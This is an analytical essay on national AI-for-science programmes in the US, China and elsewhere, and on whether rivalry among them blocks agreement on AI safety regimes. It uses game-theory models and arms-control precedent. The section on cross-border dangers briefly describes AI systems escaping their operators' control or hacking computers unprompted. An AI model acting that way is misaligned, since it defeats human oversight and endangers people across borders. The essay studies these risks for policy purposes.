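# Does competition among states building AI for science hinder agreement on safety regimes?

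## National programmes in AI for science and the agreements at issue

AI for science is the building or use of artificial intelligence systems to make scientific discoveries by proposing hypotheses, designing molecules, running experiments and interpreting the results. Since 2025 several governments have made it a national project with dedicated supercomputers, public datasets and targets, and US officials openly call it a race. The same governments face calls to agree on a safety regime for AI, meaning rules and procedures by which states reduce dangers from the technology. Such a regime could range from a channel for warnings to limits, checked by inspection, on what anyone may build. Researchers disagree about whether the race makes a regime harder to agree on.

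Rivalry here means competition in which a state cares about its position relative to another state as well as about its own gain. Two countries that both want a malaria vaccine, for example, are rivals only if at least one of them would count the other's success as a loss.

AlphaFold, a model from the company DeepMind, uses the sequence of amino acids in a protein to predict the shape the chain folds into. That shape largely determines what the protein does in the body, and working out one shape in a laboratory could take years. AlphaFold has now predicted the shapes of nearly all known proteins, according to *The Genesis Mission*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In a robotic or "self-driving" laboratory, a program picks a recipe for a new material, a robot makes and measures the material, and the program uses the measurement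 to pick the next recipe. One such robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, which CSIS estimates is more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years.

Both tools are dual use, with civilian and military applications. A chemist who knows the shape of an enzyme can look for a drug that fits it, and a weapons programme could use the same knowledge to look for a better toxin.

### The Genesis Mission

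President Trump created the American programme on 24 November 2025 by signing the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It does not name a rival, but CSIS interprets the administration's aim as restoring technological leadership against China.

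The Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, is responsible for the work. The order requires it to build an American Science and Security Platform from its supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal scientific datasets and robotic laboratories. The department must use the platform to train foundation models for science (large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks) and to create AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

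The best-known aim, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, comes from the Department of Energy's launch statement and does not appear in the order. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, has since tied the aim to all American research spending, which he put at $1 trillion a year in a talk reported in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. It is still unclear how to measure a doubling, and CSIS lists the definition of research output among the unsolved problems.

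The order also set no budget, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, and it followed large cuts to federal research grants. A year later, around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other contributions, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft of November 2026 would cap Genesis work at about $467.8 million. Gil says that money limits the mission's scale. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he disputed reports that his office diverts funds from other research.

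The projects are under way or nearly so. The Department of Energy selected 278 of them in July 2026, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. Twelve larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones followed in October. The projects listed in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a digital replica of a fusion device, tools for designing enzymes and a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures.

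The fight over appropriations has been fairly ordinary, which is some reason to take the language of wartime mobilisation less seriously. A legislature that believed it was in a second Manhattan Project would probably not have turned down $1.2 billion. But the language should be taken only slightly less seriously, because much of the computing and the best models come from private companies, whose spending does not depend on congressional approval.

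### China's "AI+" initiative and its computing network

Three months earlier, in August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued opinions on an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through six fields, the first of which is science and technology. The council asked for large scientific models, AI upgrades to major research facilities and shared datasets to speed up the "from zero to one" stage of discovery. The numerical targets in the opinions are for adoption (more than 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030). The passage on science contains no output target or budget.

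The passages on science and on global cooperation name no rival either. The State Council calls AI an "international public good", supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing it, and wants countries to assess and respond to its risks together. State media have been less diplomatic. When a large computing cluster for science opened in April 2026, the broadcaster CCTV said it would help China "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications", and Beijing Daily told researchers that they were "no longer subject to external control". The Star quotes both remarks in *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026), a report republished from the South China Morning Post.

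That cluster, in Zhengzhou, has 60,000 AI processors from the Chinese firm Sugon, twice as many as in February. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) describes it as the country's largest facility dedicated to AI for science. It belongs to a national supercomputing network, begun in 2023, that links more than 30 centres and serves over a thousand institutions. In December 2025 the network added an AI agent. A scientist types a request in ordinary language, and the agent splits the task into steps, allocates computing power, runs the simulations, analyses the output and writes a report. Xinhua's *China launches scientific-computing agent for supercomputing network* (2025) repeats the operators' claim that a day's work now takes about an hour, a figure that warrants caution because they are describing their own product.

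In 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched ScienceOne 100, a model system. *China rolls out AI system to speed scientific research* (Li, 2026) links it to more autonomous operation of the Beijing Spectrometer, a particle detector. In July the supercomputing network invited outside developers to contribute research agents and models (Yicai Global, 2026). In October supercomputing centres, universities and state research bodies began a joint programme to track which uses of AI in research succeed and why, and published more than a hundred cases (Zhao [赵], *HPC+AI for Science前沿观察计划正式启动*, 2026). According to *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy Targeting AI, Quantum Tech* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), science minister Yin Hejun has placed "AI scientist" platforms alongside fusion and synthetic biology in the new five-year plan.

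Spending on AI for science is hard to isolate. China's strategy for 2026 to 2030 has research spending growing by at least 7% a year, according to Business Standard's *Beyond AI*. A larger figure cited for the same years, 3.8 trillion yuan (about $534 billion), covers all information infrastructure, including data centres and networks, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). It is therefore not comparable with the $5 billion for Genesis, which is a single research programme.

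The American and Chinese programmes have each been described as a response to the other. *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star, has a headline in which China takes on Genesis, but its text describes Genesis as Washington's answer to "AI+". The Chinese network is older than both Genesis and "AI+". Still, treating each programme as a reply to the other contributes to the rivalry, because a government that expects its rival to see restraint as weakness will hesitate to show any.

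### Britain, the European Union, Japan and South Korea

The United Kingdom published its AI for Science strategy, backed by £137 million, a few days before Trump signed his order. The essay *AI for Science*, from the newsletter Republic of Science, judges the strategy far more comprehensive than the American document and notes that it is tied to Britain's industrial strategy. The essayist is a fellow of an organisation that helps to carry out the AI strategy, so the praise should be treated with some caution. The essay also acknowledges that Britain has much less computing power and a far smaller pool of talent than the United States or China. Britain's new Isambard-AI supercomputer has about 5,400 of Nvidia's advanced chips. The government has also sought proposals for autonomous laboratories, and its research agency ARIA has funded nine-month projects on "AI scientists".

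The European Commission adopted a strategy for AI in science in October 2025. Its centrepiece, RAISE, is meant to pool computing, data and talent across the member states. The Commission also hopes to double its main research fund's spending on AI to more than €3 billion a year. Japan's effort centres on RIKEN, the national research institute, which is developing a successor to its Fugaku supercomputer with Fujitsu and Nvidia. South Korea has ordered a new machine with Nvidia chips for its national supercomputing centre.

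None of these governments could settle a safety regime without Washington and Beijing, but they can be drawn into the rivalry between the two. Japan and the Netherlands make equipment that chip factories need, and in April 2026 American lawmakers proposed a bill to bring such allies into line with US export curbs on China within 150 days, as The Star reported. An ally that joins the curbs becomes a party to the rivalry, even if it favours cooperation in its own science strategy.

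### Rivalry in science and rivalry in frontier AI

These programmes use AI to do science, whereas the dispute over safety mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a small number of companies build. Competition in the two fields offers different rewards. Scientists publish a great deal of what they find, and a drug discovered in Shanghai can treat patients in Boston. A company keeps a frontier model's inner workings to itself, and the model's abilities carry over to hacking, intelligence work and building the next model. A lead in computing also turns into a lead in scientific discovery only slowly. Cells take time to divide and researchers have to make and test each new material, as a columnist observes in El Español's *Innovar en lo inimaginable o morir* (2026).

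In practice they overlap heavily, especially in the models. The US government does not plan to duplicate what Silicon Valley has built. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including AI, chip and cloud companies, and CSIS names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as partners. Researchers who win Genesis awards get access to the partners' advanced models and time on the national laboratories' computers.

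Export controls on chips aimed at frontier AI also affect chemists, because the processors that train a model of protein folding can often train a chatbot. Chinese researchers have complained that they have too little computing power and depend on foreign tools, and the all-Chinese cluster in Zhengzhou is partly a response. Washington has still allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese companies, according to Exame.

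Genesis also draws on the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, and the order lists "national security sites" among the mission's resources. Outside collaborators must pass vetting and comply with classification and export-control rules. One sentence of the order calls on officials to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration, but the order has no provision for agreeing on safety with anyone abroad.

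In July 2026 the US Department of Energy spoke of "AI-enabled scientific workflows"; by October it was announcing awards for "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", though the projects were much the same. The new label proves little about the research, but it does suggest that American officials now find it natural to present a geothermal survey and the pursuit of superhuman machines as one undertaking. A negotiator who wanted to restrict only the second would have to separate them again.

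For a safety regime the effect of the overlap depends on what the regime restricts. A ceiling on the training of frontier models would eventually reach the science platforms that borrow those models, and science ministries would have a reason to resist it. Controls on a few biological design tools would touch laboratories directly and leave most of the frontier contest alone. (Whether a rule can reliably tell ordinary research from dangerous work is a difficult matter in its own right.)

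### Dangers that cross borders

Three dangers come up most often in proposals for international rules. The first is misuse in biology. An AI system that helps researchers design enzymes or predict the behaviour of RNA might also help someone make a pathogen more harmful, and air travel can quickly spread an epidemic to other countries. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a course that its operators did not intend and cannot stop or correct. A system with access to networked machines may not stay in the country where it started. The third is a cyber incident, in which an AI system breaks into computers, either at a person's direction or unprompted. The attacker, the servers and the victim can easily be in three different countries.

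AI for science is particularly relevant to safety agreements because its designers give AI systems access to more resources. The Chinese agent allocates computing power across a national network, and the American order provides for AI-directed experiments in robotic laboratories. According to the report in The Star, such access could leak government data, let hackers in or expose details of weapons systems. CSIS similarly worries that Genesis models trained on sensitive federal data could reveal dual-use insights, and criticises the order for offering no framework for handling the tension between openness and security. These arguments show how a disaster could happen but give little indication of how likely one is.

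One state's rules cannot contain such dangers, partly because they bind only the laboratories and companies within its reach. A strict biosafety law in California does not restrain a careless laboratory elsewhere. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with suitable hardware can also run it in any country, under whatever law applies there, if any. China's State Council wants the country to develop open-source projects with international influence. States also tend to spend less on precautions than all of them together would want, because each bears the whole cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with everyone.

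### Four levels of agreement

"Agreement" covers too much to be useful by itself. The proposals fall into four levels, which ask for very different things.

| Level | What the states do | An example | What it costs a state that wants to stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and incident alerts | Meet regularly and warn each other when something goes wrong | A channel for reporting that an AI system has slipped its operators' control | Very little, apart from embarrassment |
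| Shared testing practice | Settle on common ways to test for dangerous abilities | A joint method for finding out whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen | Some knowledge of its own models' weaknesses |
| Limits on particular uses | Promise not to use AI for named purposes | A ban on using AI to design more transmissible viruses | One line of work, and the risk that a rival cheats |
| Verified limits on development | Accept a cap or ban whose observance the others can check | A ceiling on the computing power in any training run, with inspections | Speed, and some secrecy |

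The levels are ordered roughly by how much they burden states, not by their value. A prompt warning about an escaped pathogen could save more lives than a cap that nobody enforces. States can also hold agreements at several levels at once. The most suitable level depends partly on the danger. Alerts suit cyber incidents, where a delay of hours matters. If the fear is that some future system could not be controlled at all, a warning after the event would be of little use, and the case for verified limits is stronger.

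### What it would mean for rivalry to hinder agreement

Rivalry hinders agreements if it makes them fewer, weaker or later than they would otherwise have been. States weaken an agreement when they settle for a lower level in the table, or keep the level but drop the checks. They delay it when they sign only after the harm has occurred, or after the technology has moved past the point where the agreement would have helped. Rivalry can have one of these effects without the others. For example, two governments that set up an alert channel within months and then refuse to go further have acted promptly but reached a weak agreement. Much of the disagreement about whether rivals "can cooperate" on AI arises because people have different rows of the table in mind.

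It is hard to know how agreements would otherwise have turned out, because nobody can observe the same governments without the race. Washington and Beijing would distrust each other over trade and military matters even if neither had built a science cluster, and they would still compete over frontier AI if Genesis closed tomorrow. The absence of a treaty is therefore weak evidence about the effect of AI for science in particular. Rivalry might even produce some agreements, since adversaries need an emergency line more than friends do. The national programmes cannot settle the question, because their orders, plans and budgets are good evidence of what governments want and will fund, but not of what they would concede in a negotiation.

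There are three positions on whether competition among states hinders agreement on safety regimes. The first is that rivalry blocks agreement, because each state fears that its rivals will gain whatever it gives up. The second is that rivals can agree even on serious limits, because an engineered epidemic or an uncontrollable AI system would harm them all. The third is that a state should keep its lead, which supporters of this view regard as a protection in itself, and agree with its rivals only on narrow matters such as incident alerts.

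## The case that rivalry blocks agreement

The argument that rivalry blocks agreement applies even if every government takes the dangers of AI seriously. A minister may believe that an unrestrained race could end in an engineered epidemic, know that the rival's ministers fear the same thing, and still refuse to slow down, because doing so alone would give up the lead and leave much of the danger in place.

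Six incentives push governments towards that refusal. The evidence for them comes mostly from speeches, official documents and lobbying papers. Officials who want money and companies that want fewer rules have reason to exaggerate a race, which makes their statements somewhat less reliable.

### The incentives against holding back

A relative gain is an advantage measured against a rival's position. A state that cares about relative gains may turn down a deal that would make it safer if the deal would help the rival more. President Trump has summed up the idea as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). His administration also applies it to science. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the White House promised that the national laboratories' data and computers would help the country "to win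 and stay ahead in the AI race".

Influential people in China use similar language. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping told the party leadership to take the high ground in core AI technologies. The paper also quotes the computer scientist Gao Wen, who called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the People's Daily in 2025. Beijing's internal deliberations are closed, as Abiri acknowledges, so outsiders have to infer its motives from public messages like these.

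The second incentive is the hope that being first will bring a lasting advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the extreme case. A state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could replace the present system, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy. Trump's January 2025 AI order had a more modest aim, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google told the government that the right policies would ensure that America's lead lasts.

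Abiri thinks this hope is mistaken. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 but by only 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. These figures are now old, and models with similar user ratings might still differ greatly in their ability to hack or design weapons. Even if the hope is mistaken, it can block an agreement, because a government that expects a lasting lead will bargain on that basis.

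Fear of cheating is a separate obstacle, because it affects even governments that would hold back if their rivals did. According to Abiri, Washington rejects a global pause or strict international caps on the grounds that authoritarian competitors would ignore them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries with different values. Beijing suspects that the rules themselves would be a way to hold China back. Also in 2023, its ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development.

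States have fairly good reason to fear that rivals would cheat on an AI agreement. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look almost identical and depend on the same underlying systems, so a state can hide military work behind civilian work. Nuclear programmes, by contrast, need distinctive infrastructure that outsiders can observe.

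Prestige also makes restraint harder, because a leader who has called a technology a national achievement will find it awkward to accept a foreign limit on it. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" and that Americans had invented it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In the same speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

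Scientific results can also affect how rivals estimate a country's power. AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had no military purpose, but Chinese military researchers connected DeepMind's abilities with those of the United States more broadly, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). Rivals could easily interpret a breakthrough in protein design the same way.

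The pursuit of prestige can also encourage agreement. Xi has said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and China is seeking a larger role in writing the rules. A government that wants credit for leading the world's response to AI has a reason to sign an agreement, though perhaps not a demanding one.

The fifth incentive, secrecy around national laboratories, is the most specific to AI for science. The Genesis Mission combines data from energy, defence and health agencies under new security protocols, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. A government might let foreign experts examine a university's biology model, but it would be much more reluctant if that model ran on a platform shared with a nuclear weapons laboratory. Putting civilian science on secure government machines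 therefore increases the amount of research a state will not want outsiders to see.

Finally, some industries lose money if their government accepts limits. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that AI rules set by individual US states could hurt American competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Both companies were objecting to domestic rules, but a treaty on AI would bind companies mainly through domestic law, so a firm that opposes a licence at home has much the same reason to oppose a treaty that requires one.

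In September 2026, however, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He and his allies dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Lobbying therefore cannot fully explain the American refusal, because Trump persisted after leaders of some of the most prominent companies had asked for a slowdown.

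The companies wanted a *coordinated* slowdown, which is consistent with a race between them. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observed in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs.

### A formula for rivalry

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express the position in a formula. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) They assume that a state in a geopolitical contest tries to maximise

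security utility = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The rivalry coefficient, ψ (psi), measures how much a state minds its rival's progress. At ψ = 0 the state does not care what its rival can do, and at ψ = 1 it minds each step forward by its rival as much as it values a step of its own. If ψ is above zero and one state pauses for safety while the other continues, the pausing state's security utility falls.

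They then assume that work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. Each state therefore does as little alignment work as it can get away with. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither state can do better by changing course alone, and it has less alignment than would be best for the world. Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back.

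The formula supports the position less than it first appears to, partly because it has no term for safety. An AI disaster that harmed both states would leave their security utility unchanged, so under the formula neither has a reason to be careful. The justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, whereas misalignment is a future one. Some governments may think this way, but the justification assumes much of what the argument needs to prove.

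The rivalry coefficient, ψ, also matters less than its name suggests. In the formula, a state's alignment work affects only its own capability, so a state gains by cutting that work even at ψ = 0, when there is no rivalry. If both states race and gain the same amount of capability, each state's utility changes by that amount multiplied by (1 − ψ). When ψ is below 1, both are better off and there is no dilemma. Racing makes both worse off only if ψ is above 1, or if one adds the harm from accidents, which the formula omits.

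*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include the loss from a disaster, and reaches a more worrying result. It begins with a nuclear standoff, in which a state considers a first strike that would succeed with probability π. Success brings a prize V, failure brings a disaster with loss D, and the attempt has a fixed cost I. The strike is worth attempting only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With an even chance of success, for instance, V would have to exceed D + 2I. The worse the disaster would be, the less attractive a first strike is, which is how nuclear deterrence is supposed to work.

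In the paper's AGI race this protection disappears. The winner dominates the loser completely, so no state need fear retaliation. Nor does a state make a global catastrophe any less likely by waiting. It faces D whether or not it deploys its system, so even a much worse expected disaster would not make it more cautious.

This is probably the strongest formal version of the claim that rivalry blocks agreement, because it explains why even a shared fear of catastrophe might not help. But it assumes that waiting is useless, which is plausible only if the rival will go ahead regardless. If an agreement stopped the rival, waiting would be useful again, and D would affect the calculation again. The model is therefore a much stronger argument against holding back alone than against holding back together.

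### An illustration with three sizes of prize

A small example shows how the value of being ahead can change the whole problem. Its numbers are invented, so it can show what follows from certain assumptions but not how large the real prize or danger is.

Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains a prize R for being ahead and the other loses R. The danger created by racing also lowers both payoffs by 4, so the racer gets R − 4 and the other gets −R − 4. If both race, neither gets ahead, but the danger is greater and each gets −6. It is reasonable to assume that a second racer adds to the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that hurried development leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability.

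| Prize R | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Both hold back | Best choice if the other holds back | Best choice if the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −5 | −6 | 0 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 3 | −1 | −7 | −6 | 0 | Hold back | Race |
| 5 | 1 | −9 | −6 | 0 | Race | Race |

At R = 1, if the rival holds back, a state gets 0 by holding back and 1 − 4 = −3 by racing. If the rival races, the state gets −1 − 4 = −5 by holding back and −6 by racing. Holding back is better in both cases, so the states hardly need an agreement.

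At R = 3, racing alone gives 3 − 4 = −1 and holding back alone gives −3 − 4 = −7. If the rival holds back, the state still does better to hold back too, getting 0 rather than −1. If the rival races, the state does better to race, getting −6 rather than −7. Each state therefore wants to match the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts.

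In a stag hunt, whether a state should hold back depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. If it puts that probability at p, holding back is worth −7(1 − p) on average and racing is worth −p − 6(1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half, so the state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. At R = 3.5, this threshold rises to 75%. At R = 4, the state would gain nothing by holding back even if it were certain that its rival would too.

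At R = 5, racing alone gives 5 − 4 = 1 and holding back alone gives −5 − 4 = −9. Racing is now the better choice whether the rival holds back (1 rather than 0) or races (−6 rather than −9), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that each reason correctly will both race and get −6, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back.

The danger is the same at all three values of R, and mutual restraint is always worth 6 more to each state than a mutual race. Only the prize for being ahead changes. By R = 5, it is large enough to prevent an agreement that both states would prefer and that they could have kept at R = 1 without promising anything. This is the best argument for taking the language of winning seriously, because a government that convinces itself that the winner takes everything raises R in its own calculations, whatever the technology can actually do.

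The six incentives affect different parts of the example. Relative gains, the hope of a lasting lead and prestige increase R. Fear of cheating reduces p, which matters most in the stag hunt. Secrecy makes it harder for a state to find out what its rival has done. Companies that would lose from restraint have a reason to tell their government that R is large and p is small.

R is probably smaller in AI for science than in frontier AI because scientists publish so much of what they find, and a rule that covered only scientific work might be easy to agree on. But Washington tends to treat the two fields as one, and negotiators who do the same will approach a modest rule about biological tools as though frontier AI were at stake.

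### Mistrust and verification

Abiri's article links these incentives to the failure of international rules. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Once several countries believe this, each country's deregulation gives the others a reason to deregulate. The belief also makes each power wary of binding international limits, which might restrain it more than its rival. Abiri attributes the weakness of international declarations on AI since 2023 to this process, although ordinary disagreement about what to regulate could also produce weak declarations.

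The article also argues that mistrust blocks credible verification. A state that distrusts its rival will not believe the rival's declarations and will fear that inspectors are spies. Each side then tries to learn the truth by hacking the other, which gives both more to hide. AI makes this worse because developers train models inside commercial data centres, and a thief can copy a finished model's weights as a file.

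This account of verification is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Abiri's remark about mistrust is a comment on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, China steals the weights of an American model, both countries speed up development, and American officials consider an arms-control treaty but prefer to extend their lead. A scenario can show that this sequence is coherent, but not that real governments would refuse inspections, because Kokotajlo and colleagues decided what the governments would do.

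Abiri does not think the blockage is inevitable either. He thinks that racing without rules makes every country less secure, and he calls for early limits that states can verify. His article is still good evidence that politicians and companies use the race to resist regulation.

China's rules are a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument. When Beijing completed its measures on generative AI in 2023, it dropped a proposal for blanket licensing in advance, and scholars cited by Abiri see competition as one reason. But it kept security assessments, strict content controls and a requirement that companies file details of their algorithms. A state can evidently compete and still impose substantial burdens on its own companies when its leaders want the rules for their own reasons. It is less clear whether it would accept similar burdens at a rival's request.

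### Promises and checked agreements

In a prisoner's dilemma, promises fail even if each state trusts the other's. At R = 5 in the illustration, a state certain that its rival will keep its promise gets 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. More summits and warmer relations would not help unless they changed these payoffs.

An agreement with checks changes the payoffs. Suppose monitors catch a state that races in secret with probability q, early enough for the other state to start racing too. A cheat gets −6 if caught and 1 if not, so cheating is worth 1 − 7q on average, while honesty is worth 0. Cheating is therefore better than honesty only if q is below one seventh, or about 14%, so even fairly poor monitoring would deter it.

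A state can punish cheating by abandoning its own restraint, so no world police force is needed. The threat is credible because a state that discovers it has been deceived does better by racing (−6) than by continuing to hold back (−9).

A larger prize makes the monitors' job harder. At R = 10, a successful cheat gets 6, and the monitors would need a 50% chance of catching it to deter it. At R = 20, they would need about a 73% chance. If a few months' lead were enough to win for good, discovery might come too late to matter, and no realistic system would deter a cheat. So the claim that rivalry blocks even monitored agreements depends heavily on how decisive the first-mover advantage is.

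Work on arms control also suggests that the main obstacle to agreement is monitoring rather than the desire to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that arms races with the structure of a stag hunt, which it calls trust dilemmas, are relatively common between states. To explain why successful arms treaties are nonetheless so rare, it cites research by Andrew Coe and Vaynman. They found that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, so rivals that want an agreement can still fail to reach one.

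Brundage, who believes that unrestrained competition invites disaster, argues that the immediate incentives of companies and countries favour cutting corners, but that countries also have a higher-level incentive to escape the race if the sacrifice is manageable. In the illustration, that incentive is the difference between −6 and 0. A government can have both incentives at once, so one that races today might also fund a system of checks that would let it stop.

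Defenders of this view can reply that rivalry also prevents states from building such a system. A government determined to stay ahead may refuse inspectors to keep its options open, then claim that it needs secrecy. This is a serious objection to verified limits on development, where states have the most to gain and the checks would be most intrusive. It is a much weaker objection to incident alerts, which a rival can judge without inspecting a laboratory.

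## The case that rivals can agree because the danger is shared

In arms control, rivalry is a reason for an agreement as well as an obstacle to one, because states that trust each other have little need to limit each other's weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin included this idea in their definition of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), writing that military relations between likely adversaries contain "strong elements of mutual interest" as well as conflict (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, keep down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the violence if war breaks out.

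In *The Future of Arms Control*, Schelling called military preparations "nonzero-sum", meaning that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Even committed cold warriors accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate about something. As the political scientist Robert Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, it was bolder to claim that the two had major reasons to cooperate in military policy itself, where most people expected the sharpest conflict.

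Surprise attack was the main example. If striking first brings a large advantage, a peaceful state that expects war may attack because it thinks it will otherwise be attacked. A state can therefore be safer when its enemy's missiles are hard to destroy, since an enemy that could survive a first strike has less reason to strike first. A race to superintelligence could be similar if each state hurries mainly because it expects the other to.

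Schelling and Halperin did not think such cooperation would be easy. "Military collaboration with potential enemies is not a concept that comes naturally," they wrote, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019). Jervis also gives reason for caution about how much a shared danger can achieve. He attributes the success of arms control under Mikhail Gorbachev less to clever ideas than to changes inside the Soviet Union. Both sides had already faced the danger of nuclear war for decades by then.

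### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues calculate in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) how bad a disaster would have to be for selfish states to prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. These affiliations matter less than the paper's assumptions, because anyone can check the algebra.

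In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to build superintelligence first, but a system built that way has a 15% chance of escaping control. A state that pauses builds more slowly, but its system has no chance of escaping control. If the state that builds superintelligence first keeps control of it, that state gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1, the loser gets 0. If the winner's system escapes control, both states get −C. C can exceed 1 because extinction could be much worse than any victory would be good.

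The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers' opinions, and nobody has measured the real risk. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the chance that its own system would be safe and r is the same chance for its rival's system. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

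Evenly matched states that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its advantage depends on σ (sigma), the model's measure of uncertainty. At σ = 0.1, the lone racer's chance of winning rises to 82%. With W = 1, the formula then gives these payoffs for three values of C:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Racing alone | Pausing alone | Both race | Stable outcomes |
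|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

At C = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at C = 4 it is a stag hunt, like the earlier example with a prize of R = 3. At C = 10, each state does better by pausing even if its rival races, so the moratorium does not depend on trust.

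The general conditions for evenly matched states are:

- Both pausing is stable if C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) / [2(1 − s)] − 1.
- Both racing is stable if C ≤ sW(e^B − 1) / [2(1 − s)] − 1.

Here s = 0.85 is the safety of a racing state, and B = (1 − s)/σ is the boost a state gets from cutting corners. With the same W and σ as in the table, mutual pausing becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6, and mutual racing remains stable until C exceeds about 8.9. A moratorium can therefore hold once the drop from defeat to catastrophe is about 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat.

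Roussel and colleagues call the three situations in the table Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A fourth, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the other state races because cutting corners on safety is its best chance of catching up.

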